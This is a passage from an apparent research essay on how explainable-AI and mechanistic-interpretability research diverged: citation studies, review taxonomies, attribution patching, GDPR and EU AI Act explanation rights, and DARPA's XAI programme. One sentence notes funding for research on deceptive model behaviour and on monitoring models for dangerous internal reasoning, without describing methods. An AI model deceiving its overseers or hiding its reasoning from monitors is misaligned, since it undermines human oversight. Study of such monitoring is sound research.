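The overview gives reasons why alignment readers might lose interest in XAI. It describes experiments in which explanations did little to help people predict a model's behaviour or notice its mistakes. It also says that every approach so far had made models less accurate or slower to train or run, and that the case for adopting such methods is weak for readers worried about a race between AI developers. These objections concern the methods that surveys collected, so a better taxonomy wouldn't have answered them.

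Hase and Shen were more positive about XAI but thought it neglected problems that matter for alignment. They thought that explaining agents, which plan and act over time, was plausibly the most important area for people concerned about long-term safety, and found surprisingly few papers on it. They also noticed that researchers in computer vision, NLP and general machine learning often failed to cite very similar methods from one another's fields. Alignment researchers were therefore not unusual in overlooking work from related fields, even if their forums made it easier to do so.

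The separation also affected what XAI reviewers could find. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science and found 960 works from 2024 on "interpretable machine learning", but only 23 that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning". They explain that databases don't list blogs and forums, and that some researchers do related work without using the term. A reviewer who followed a standard search procedure could have missed most of the mechanistic literature without being prejudiced against it.

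Alignment researchers eventually wrote reviews of their own. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves wanted to reduce "research debt", which builds up when researchers don't explain their ideas clearly to outsiders. Nanda had given the same reason for his glossary, and XAI researchers had said much the same in their surveys about helping newcomers. Bereska and Gavves divide interpretability into behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic approaches, which gives work on circuits a main category of its own, separate from saliency maps.

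## How far the communities cite each other, and signs of merging

The claim that alignment researchers overlooked earlier work is based largely on examples. Citation data could show how common such oversights are, but only if we know how often neighbouring groups normally cite each other. Studies of NLP, computer vision and research on data tables provide some of that background, but none directly compares XAI with mechanistic interpretability.

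### Interpretability research inside NLP

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied how much interpretability and analysis papers influence the rest of NLP. Their category includes any paper meant to deepen understanding of how NLP models behave or work internally, so papers on attribution and papers on circuits get the same label.

They began with every paper from ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, from 2018 to 2023. They then added the papers these cite and the papers that cite them, for a total of 185,384 papers in the network. A program trained on titles and abstracts predicted the subject area of each added paper. In two extra checks of how well it recognised interpretability papers, it was right 78 and 88 percent of the time.

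A few papers collect most of the citations in any field, so averages mislead. Mosbach and colleagues used the citation success index instead:

CSI(A, B) = chance that a random paper from group A has more citations than a random paper from group B

Suppose the papers in group A have 1, 3 and 50 citations and those in group B have 2, 4 and 5. Group A has a much higher average, but its paper has more citations in only four of the nine possible pairings, so its index is 44 percent. Among papers from 2023, an interpretability paper had a 57.1 percent chance of having more citations than one on machine translation. Only papers on ethics and on large language models scored higher that year.

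Their other measure, betweenness centrality, captures how often a paper lies on the shortest route between two others:

betweenness of v = sum, over all pairs of other papers, of (shortest routes through v ÷ all shortest routes)

A survey gets a high score if it is the only connection between two clusters of papers, because every route between them passes through it. The median score for interpretability papers was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the median for papers on large language models, which was 1.95 × 10⁻⁷.

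Most citations to interpretability papers came from other areas of NLP, though the same is true of many other subjects. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61 percent of whom didn't work on interpretability. Of those outsiders, 60 percent said interpretability had given them research ideas. Respondents generally thought NLP would have progressed more slowly without it, but not that progress would have been impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than the outsiders did.

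The influence looks weaker among the most prominent papers. Authors cite the best-known interpretability papers mostly as background. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects, 28 weren't strongly influenced by any interpretability work, according to Semantic Scholar's automatic labels.

This is weak evidence about research on forums. The starting set leaves out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's online articles, as well as BlackboxNLP and the main machine learning conferences. Work from those places enters the network only if it cites an ACL or EMNLP paper or is cited by one. A forum post that made no reference to NLP research, which is what the critics complained about, would probably never appear. Because the network selects for contact between the groups, it can't be used to measure how common such posts were.

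The survey fills a little of this gap because respondents could name any work that had influenced them, and some named blog posts. The influential works that Mosbach and colleagues discuss include ROME and the Anthropic article that described a "residual stream", which a language model's components read from and write to. Some respondents also had ties to both communities. They included David Bau, one of ROME's inventors, and Peter Hase, who had summarized interpretability papers for alignment readers. But 41 percent of respondents were PhD students, and the team recruited partly through its own contacts, so we can't use the survey to estimate how many NLP researchers read the forums.

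### How inward-looking nearby fields are

Researchers in every field cite their own community more than others. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, measured this for 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024. The papers came from conferences and journals in NLP and computer vision and from NeurIPS, which stands for all of machine learning in their data. Their measure is:

propensity = citations from one community to another ÷ the number expected if authors chose papers at random

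Each community reportedly cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as much as expected in 2022–2024. That estimate uses links that a program inferred, largely from how similar the papers were, and not from reference lists. The same calculation with 138,049 real citations between the papers gave a range of 1.99 to 2.26.

Propensity has a ceiling, which is lower for larger communities. NLP supplied 41.3 percent of the papers, so if NLP authors cited nothing but NLP, their figure would be only about 2.4. Multiplying each propensity by the size of the community that receives the citations shows roughly where the citations went:

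| Citing papers | To NLP | To machine learning | To vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Machine learning | 16% | 65% | 20% |
| Vision | 5% | 32% | 64% |

NLP has the lowest propensity to cite itself, at 1.99, but it is the most inward-looking of the three. These percentages cover only citations within the collection, a median of four per paper.

In the real citations, vision papers cited machine learning slightly more than expected by chance (1.12). Muntakim and colleagues conclude that every flow between communities falls below chance, but this holds only for their inferred links.

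The real citations give a range of normal gaps. After adjusting for community size, a vision paper was about twice as likely to cite another vision paper as to cite a machine learning paper (2.12 ÷ 1.12), and about 19 times as likely to cite another vision paper as to cite an NLP paper (2.12 ÷ 0.11). Vision and NLP researchers mostly work on different data, so a wide gap between them needn't mean that either group is careless. If XAI researchers cited each other twice as readily as they cite mechanistic work, that would be unremarkable, but a 19-fold gap would be harder to excuse because the two groups often study the same models.

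### What one mechanistic review cites

Reference lists offer a quick way to check whether XAI's best-known reviews reached mechanistic researchers. The review by Sharkey and colleagues is a good one to check because it has a very long reference list and its 29 authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities.

Thirteen of the landmark XAI texts from 2016 to 2021 divide into four conceptual or opinion papers and nine surveys. The list contains all four of the former and none of the latter:

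| Kind of text | In the reference list | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual or opinion | Lipton; Doshi-Velez and Kim; Miller; Rudin | None |
| Survey | None | Guidotti and colleagues; Adadi and Berrada; Gilpin and colleagues; *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*; Barredo Arrieta and colleagues; Vilone and Longo; Linardatos and colleagues; *Interpretable Machine Learning*; Schwalbe and Finzel |
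| Method | LIME; SHAP; Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++; Anchors |

The chance of getting exactly this split by picking four of the thirteen texts at random is 1 in 715. Gilpin does appear in the list, but for a later paper about explaining AI systems to society, which Sharkey and colleagues cite when they discuss the legal right to an explanation.

They use the conceptual papers mainly as a source of criticism. They cite Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, for the point that interpretability researchers have many different motives, and Rudin to support the complaint that researchers fail to compare their tools with methods that involve no interpretability. They cite Doshi-Velez and Kim again, with Miller, to argue that the field evaluates its tools too leniently. All of these arguments are useful in a paper about circuits, whereas a catalogue of attribution methods is less relevant.

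Among XAI reviews, the paper cites a 2024 technical review of gradient-based attribution and Jacovi's study of XAI citations. It also introduces its subject by naming nine recent reviews of mechanistic interpretability and related topics, including Bereska and Gavves's. Mechanistic researchers can now get an overview of earlier work from reviews by their own and neighbouring communities, so they have little need for the general XAI surveys.

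One reference list is a very small sample, and another team might have cited Barredo Arrieta and colleagues in its first paragraph. A fuller count would include the reference list in Bereska and Gavves's review, as well as the number of main circuit papers that recent XAI surveys cite. If those surveys cite the papers on induction heads and ROME but no review of mechanistic interpretability, both communities are probably reading each other's original research but not each other's reviews.

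### Testing whether labels drive citation

Two groups may rarely cite each other because they study different things or because they use different names for the same thing. Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026), in *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, tried to measure the effect of different names in a field that studies how to get answers from data tables. Researchers there call their work "text-to-SQL" (turning questions into database queries), "table question answering" or "data analysis agents".

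The test had four steps:

1. They extracted the reference lists of 181 papers and found 999 citations between them.
2. They gave 172 of the papers one of the three labels. One program counted the relevant terms in each title and abstract, and a language model classified the same text separately. The two agreed on 86 percent of papers, and the team reviewed the rest by hand.
3. They listed every pair in which the first paper could have cited the second, because the second came out in the same year or earlier. This left 18,243 pairs.
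4. They compared pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels. They then shuffled the labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

Papers cited 10.6 percent of the earlier papers that shared their label, about six times the rate for those that didn't (1.8 percent). Shuffling almost never produced so large a gap.

The ratio alone doesn't show that labels affect citation, because turning a question into a database query is a different task from analysing a spreadsheet. But Gomm and colleagues also recorded what each system could do, such as finding the right table or presenting the result. Among systems with the same label, the citation rate rose from 5.6 to 18.5 percent as the number of shared abilities increased. Among systems with different labels, it never rose above 3 percent. When labels differed, papers on similar systems were apparently no more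 likely to cite each other than papers on dissimilar ones.

Gomm and colleagues have an interest in showing that the area is fragmented, because they propose a new name to unite it. They don't describe any adjustment for self-citation, which would raise the citation rate within a label if researchers tend to stay with one task. They also point out that a missing citation doesn't prove that researchers hadn't heard of the work.

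The same approach would suit XAI and mechanistic interpretability, with some changes. Researchers could collect papers and forum posts on a few problems that both groups study, such as finding which parts of a language model store a fact. They would then:

1. Label each work by how its authors describe it in the title and abstract, for example as "explainable AI" or "mechanistic".
2. Remove those words, and have people who can't see the labels record which model the work studies, which components it examines and whether it includes a causal test.
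3. List the pairs in which a citation was possible, using exact dates, because a paper from January can't cite one from November of the same year.
4. Exclude pairs that share an author, and run a second version that excludes pairs from the same laboratory.
5. Compare citation rates only among pairs with similar content, and shuffle the labels only within those groups.

Suppose works with similar content cite each other in 10 percent of possible cases when they share a label and in 9 percent when they don't. The communities would then be separate mainly because they study different things. If the rates were instead 10 and 2 percent, the labels, or the social circles that go with them, would be reducing citations between similar works.

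It would be harder to separate the effect of names on citations from that of social circles. A study could follow NLP researchers who began calling their work mechanistic. If their new papers gained citations from the mechanistic community while their methods stayed the same, the word itself probably helped. But these researchers may also have started attending different workshops, which could explain some of the new citations.

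### Signs of merging

Some reviewers now treat the two fields as one. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who place mechanistic interpretability inside XAI, sort mechanistic work by three criteria of their own:

- Scope is the part of the network under study, from a single neuron to an attention head, a layer or a whole circuit.
- Task is the immediate goal. Researchers may want to locate a feature, discover a circuit or separate features that share a neuron.
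- Nature of analysis is either observation, which leaves the network alone, or intervention, which changes something to see what happens.

In their notation, a network consists of neurons V and weighted connections E, and a circuit is a subset of each:

C = (V_C, E_C), where V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E

In this scheme, the scope of the work on induction heads is a circuit, its task is discovering that circuit, and it is intervention-based because the team switched heads off. The third criterion improves on the standard XAI categories, which don't record causal tests. However, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also count changes to a network's inputs as interventions. Deleting a word to see how a prediction changes would therefore qualify, and the criterion wouldn't separate circuit analysis from the simplest kind of attribution.

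They also write that the quarrel between mechanistic and NLP researchers led to a productive dialogue in which both sides began combining their methods. A review can put two literatures under one heading without changing how anyone works, so research papers are better evidence of merging.

One example is attribution patching. Activation patching, described earlier, copies activity between two runs of a model one component at a time, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates the result from a gradient:

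estimated effect ≈ (activity in run 2 − activity in run 1) × change in output per unit of activity in run 1

If a component's activity is 2 in the first run and 5 in the second, and the output rises by 0.1 for each unit, the estimated effect is 0.3. A single gradient calculation covers every component. This is essentially the calculation behind many saliency maps, applied to internal components instead of the input. The estimate can be badly wrong when the output doesn't change at a constant rate, so researchers may still want to check the important components with real patching.

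Sharkey and colleagues cite three papers on attribution patching. In one of them, published in 2024 at the NLP community's workshop BlackboxNLP, Syed, Rager and Conmy reported that attribution patching outperformed an earlier automated way of finding circuits. Sharkey and colleagues also cite two other papers from that year's workshop, both co-written by Neel Nanda. A year earlier, Nanda had conceded that his community hadn't engaged with specialised NLP venues.

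The review's authorship is another sign of merging. Mor Geva, an NLP researcher, co-wrote both the review and the study of NLP citations. Stephen Casper, who had accused safety researchers of renaming older ideas, also co-wrote the review.

Reviewers in mechanistic interpretability have also widened what they count as part of the field. In 2024, Bereska and Gavves treated concept-based interpretability as separate from mechanistic interpretability. A year later, Sharkey and colleagues classed it as one of the two main approaches within mechanistic interpretability. Researchers who take this approach choose a concept first and then look for the part of the network that represents it, often with a probe. The other approach, reverse engineering, starts from the network's parts.

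Sharkey and colleagues place this research in a common history with three threads. The first is work on inherently interpretable models. The second developed around large networks and the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?", and includes LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. The third is mechanistic work, which studies how a model solves a whole class of problems. They count feature visualization and network dissection as early mechanistic work, although both predate the mechanistic community.

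These signs show that the mechanistic and NLP communities increasingly share researchers, workshops and methods. The evidence that they are merging with the wider XAI community is much weaker. It consists mostly of reviewers on each side extending their own categories to cover the other side's work, which can happen even if the two groups still read different papers.

### Whether mechanistic reviews steer their own field

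Sharkey and colleagues openly tried to influence future research with a "forward-facing review" of problems that the field might benefit from prioritizing. Unlike most survey authors, they also had a possible route to influence through their funder. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, paid for the review and commented on drafts. Its later grants for research on deceptive behaviour overlap with one of the review's goals, monitoring models for dangerous internal reasoning.

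That sequence is only weak evidence that the review shaped the funding. The funder might have commissioned the review because it was already interested in deception. In his 2021 prompt for Open Philanthropy, Olah had also asked for ways to catch unexpected safety problems, so the priority is older than the review.

Some of the advice is older too. In 2022, Räuker and colleagues complained that interpretability research had produced little of practical use. In 2024, many respondents to a survey by Mosbach and colleagues said that the research lacked usefulness and rarely led to better models, and a quarter of the answers about what was missing mentioned a unified understanding. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still wrote that the field had produced few tools that made leading systems safer in practice. The three papers aren't independent, since Casper co-wrote the first and third and Geva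 the second and third. But the later authors would have had less reason to repeat the complaint if it had quickly changed what researchers did.

Respondents also disagreed about whether research should have to help improve language models. Several told Mosbach and colleagues that understanding the models is worthwhile science even if it doesn't improve them. A researcher who holds this view could read every list of open problems and reasonably not change what they work on.

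A more specific recommendation would be easier to test. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority of mechanistic research covers transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers may therefore mistake a quirk of transformers for a general fact about neural networks. Someone could compare the share of mechanistic papers on other types of network before and after 2025, then do the same for a similarly neglected topic that the review didn't mention. If only the share on other networks rose, that would suggest the review had some effect, unless another type of network had become popular.

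## Other causes: software, law, funding and the models of the time

A new type of network can change what researchers study whether or not a review recommends it. Software, law and funding can do the same. The case that XAI reviews only recorded an agenda set by these forces starts with the order of dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Štrumbelj and Kononenko use game theory to explain individual predictions |
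| February 2016 | LIME's inventors release it |
| April 2016 | The EU adopts its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| August 2016 | DARPA presents its XAI programme to possible applicants |
| 2017 | SHAP appears, and DARPA's teams start work |
| 2018 | Guidotti, Adadi, Gilpin and their colleagues publish the first major surveys |
| 2019–2020 | IBM's taxonomy and the surveys by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and by Vilone and Longo follow |

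Both leading tools, the European law and the American funding were therefore in place before the first major surveys came out.

### Software that works on any model

LIME and SHAP are software packages as well as published methods, and a programmer can use either without knowing how the model works. With LIME, the programmer supplies some data, a function that returns the model's predictions, and a case to explain, and the package draws a chart of the most important features. The same few lines of code work for a neural network or for a scoring service that a bank rents from a vendor. Finding a circuit, by contrast, requires access to the model's weights and a good deal of expert time.

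Comparing SHAP with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper gives a rough idea of how much the software mattered. The 2010 paper based its scores on Shapley values, as SHAP did seven years later. Jacovi found that it was among the ten mathematics papers XAI mathematicians cited most, but SHAP became the standard tool. SHAP's software package is a likely reason, but there are other possible reasons. SHAP's inventors also showed that several existing methods, including LIME, fitted one framework, and by 2017 many more people had models to explain.

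SHAP's software also reached other fields. Jacovi's list of the computer science XAI papers most cited elsewhere includes a paper on tree models that describes a fast version of SHAP. Five of the other nine papers, dating from 2002 to 2010, are about measuring the importance of variables in random forests or small neural networks. Scientists outside computer science evidently wanted importance scores for their inputs long before any XAI taxonomy included a category for such scores.

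Citation counts don't include data scientists who use SHAP at work but never publish. In the survey described earlier, practitioners often chose a method because it was convenient, which fits the software explanation well. But convenience can't explain why LIME's inventors decided to explain single predictions.

### A right to reasons

The GDPR gave people a reason to want explanations of single decisions. It entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes automated decisions about them. It mentions an explanation of the specific decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether a "right to explanation" existed. If it did, listing the features behind a decision looked like an obvious way to comply, since a company could do this without publishing its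 model.

Technical researchers noticed the debate. The third most cited paper in Jacovi's mathematics list is Goodman and Flaxman's article on the regulation and the right to explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel also describe researchers and companies developing new frameworks that put more emphasis on accountability and this right.

They seem to have read little law, however. *Accountable Algorithms* received 44.4 percent of the citations from XAI computer scientists to XAI papers in law. This and the other percentages in Jacovi's list fit a total of 54 citations, 24 of them to that paper. A multiple of 54 would also fit, but even a few hundred citations would be few for a collection of 5,199 papers. The count leaves out some legal reading because the database filed Goodman and Flaxman's article under mathematics.

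Law more plausibly increased demand for existing explanation tools than prompted their development. LIME came out two months before the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, and US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s.

The EU's top court did not clarify how the GDPR requires automated decisions to be explained until 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she must be given a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied" that lets her understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, and neither is listing every step of the calculation.

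Feature attribution seems to suit the part about which data mattered. But the "actually applied" standard is hard to meet with LIME, which approximates a model from outside, and easier to meet with a short decision tree or an exact additive model. SmarterArticles also reports that three German researchers have shown that the most popular explanation methods can't reveal whether a decision was wrong, which is what someone challenging a refusal most needs to know.

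Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a more explicit right. Someone who believes a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the AI system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A loan applicant would ask the bank that used the system, not the company that built it. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for businesses that use these systems, notes that the right also applies when a person decides on the basis of an AI system's output, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions.

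An attribution score would meet only part of such a request, because it does not show the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could overrule the system or ever did.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems have been harder to implement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to comply. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, legislators postponed these rules:

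- Rules for the listed high-risk uses, which include lending, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.
- Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 was not postponed, so formally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can use the right before December 2027. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps an old credit model might therefore avoid the new duty for years, although the GDPR would still apply.

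All of this came far too late to explain why attribution was popular in 2018. It could still affect which methods researchers develop next.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA had more direct control over what researchers did, because it paid them. David Gunning's slides for the applicants' meeting of 11 August 2016 describe the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions and needs to understand the reasons for them. The first item on the list of what a system should provide is "an explanation of individual decisions". Applicants could propose three kinds of method:

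- Deep explanation modifies deep learning so that a network learns features people can understand.
- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow.
- Model induction infers an understandable model from any other model, treated as a black box.

DARPA's categories closely resemble the ones that reviewers popularised from 2018. Its "interpretable models" are what reviewers call inherently interpretable, and its "model induction" covers methods they call post hoc and model-agnostic. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), give work by LIME's inventors as their example of model induction, and say that DARPA based its strategies on promising research at the time. So DARPA's categories also partly described what researchers had already done.

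Gunning expected to fund about 8 to 12 teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose 11, and at those rates four years of work would cost:

11 × $0.8 million × 4 ≈ $35 million

11 × $2 million × 4 = $88 million

DARPA also funded reviewing. Its plan required a separate team to summarise psychological theories of explanation, with an interim report after six months and a final one after a year. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), which has about 60 pages of bibliography, is the clearest case of a literature review that followed a research agenda rather than setting one. Its stated purpose is to distil the ideas "that pertain to the DARPA XAI Program".

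Gunning's 2016 diagram plotted accuracy against explainability and labelled the explainability axis "notional". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later adapted the diagram, and Rudin criticised it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) still describes the programme's goal as a range of options between performance and explainability.

DARPA probably also helped establish the field's name. Schwalbe and Finzel cite Adadi and Berrada for the claim that "XAI" became popular after DARPA wrote about it. Gunning and Aha explain that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" to emphasise explanations that people could use and the psychology of explanation. Fuzzy logic researchers had used the other words for years, so the choice may have made their work easier to overlook.

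It is less clear that DARPA favoured post hoc attribution. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a review written while the programme was still running, describes the programme as focused largely on local and post hoc explanations of deep learning. But one of the teams, led by the company Charles River Analytics, looked inside networks for concepts that users had defined, such as objects in an image, then added or removed each concept to measure its effect on the output. This method is much closer to later work on model internals than to LIME. DARPA's test problems also involved images, video and simulated drones, not credit records.

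DARPA also asked for tests on people before Doshi-Velez and Kim did. In the programme's experiments, people would perform a task in four conditions: with explanations, without them, with partial explanations, and with an ordinary system that couldn't produce explanations. Comparing the first two shows whether the explanations help. Comparison with the ordinary system shows whether making a model explainable has reduced its performance.

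Yet the share of new methods tested on people did not noticeably rise in the first years of DARPA's programme, which weakens any simple claim that funding set the agenda. Even with tens of millions of dollars, eleven teams were probably too few to change the habits of a fast-growing field. Researchers outside the programme may have treated it much as they treated the reviews, adopting its name and categories but not its experiments.

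Members of the Charles River team looked back on the programme as it ended. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, draw four lessons:

- An explanation has to fit its particular situation closely.
- Many AI agents that seem to perform well are so brittle that explaining them makes little sense.
- Causal models allow rich explanations, but it is often unclear how to present them.
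- People form wildly wrong ideas of how an AI system works and are slow to give them up.

The first lesson is a reason to doubt general-purpose tools as well as general-purpose taxonomies. A bank can run LIME on any model, but the resulting list of feature weights may not suit the applicant or the loan officer.

### Images, tables and language

The models of the time also made attribution attractive. An image classifier usually gives one answer per picture, and a common input size is 224 by 224 pixels. One score per pixel makes 50,176 scores, which are too many to read individually but easy to view as a coloured map. A credit model has perhaps 23 named features, and their scores fit on a bar chart.

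Language models are harder to explain by scoring each input because they produce long answers. If a model reads 2,000 words and writes 1,000, scoring the effect of every input word on every output word gives two million numbers. Researchers can combine these scores, but they then have to decide which parts of the answer matter. A written explanation is easier to read, which may be why such explanations have become more common in NLP research, but a fluent explanation may not reflect what the model did.

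NLP researchers only occasionally borrowed saliency methods from computer vision, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Engineers had developed attention to improve machine translation, but it also gave NLP researchers something new to inspect. Researchers in both fields could read the same XAI reviews, so their different preferences are more likely to come from their data, models and training than from the reviews.

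Access to models may also have mattered. A researcher outside a company often can't see the weights of its commercial models, which rules out circuit analysis, while LIME needs only predictions. This helps explain the appeal of model-agnostic tools in lending and criminal justice, where vendors keep their models secret. Restricted access can't explain the popularity of saliency maps, because most use gradients and therefore need the network itself. Researchers could also download the weights of many standard image classifiers. Access probably matters more now that many of the most capable language models are commercial, and it gives the companies' employees an advantage in studying internals.

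### Which came first?

If reviews influenced what researchers studied, a topic's share of research should change after a prominent review names it, and change more among authors who cite that review. If reviews described changes already under way, the share should change before the review appears, and the change should be similar whether or not authors cite it.

The dates mostly suggest that the surveys recorded existing interest in attribution rather than created it. LIME and SHAP came before the taxonomies, and attribution's share of NLP papers fell after the surveys had featured it prominently.

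The first articles on circuits in image models and the move to language models also came before the main reviews. Those reviews may still have brought the work to new readers.

The dates can't settle whether a review accelerated a trend that was already under way. For that, researchers would need to compare authors. They could take people who had published on XAI before 2018, note which of them later cited a particular survey, and calculate:

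possible effect = change among authors who cite the survey − change among authors who don't

Suppose the share of papers using local attribution rises from 20 to 35 percent among those that cite the survey and from 20 to 30 percent among the rest. Software, law or new models could explain the ten-point rise common to both groups, and the survey could explain the extra five points among papers that cite it.

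Even those five points might not be due to the survey, because someone who has already decided to use LIME may look for a survey to cite in the introduction. The researchers would also need to check when each author changed methods. If authors usually took up LIME a year before they first cited the survey, the survey can't be the reason they switched. Jacovi's collection could supply most of the data, but someone would still have to record which methods each paper used.

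The same test could detect whether a review slowed a change in methods. If researchers who cited the early surveys kept using attribution on language models while similar researchers who had not cited them switched to other methods, the surveys may have prolonged the use of methods that suited older models.

### Reviews and tools together

Reviews and other causes can act together. A hospital team that wants to explain a model for reading scans may know nothing about XAI. A survey gives it the names of a few methods, such as SHAP, and a software package lets it try one the same afternoon. The team might not have tried SHAP if either had been missing.

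The growth of XAI in medicine is compatible with this. It was especially fast in 2016, 2018 and 2021. Surveys from 2018 cannot explain the growth in 2016, and most medical teams probably did not have time to read one, run a study and publish it before the end of 2018. By 2021 they had had time to do so, but they had also had time to learn about the tools from colleagues, and many more hospitals were trying machine learning.

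In finance, a compliance officer who is legally required to give reasons for refusals could find LIME in a survey and ask an engineer to install the package. LIME's adoption would then depend on the law and the available software as well as the survey.

Researchers could separate these influences by comparing explanation methods from the same years that had a software package, a place in the main surveys, both, or neither. If packaged methods spread through medicine equally well whether or not a survey named them, the surveys added little. If methods spread widely only when they had both, then reviews influenced which methods applied researchers chose, but only among those that were ready to use.
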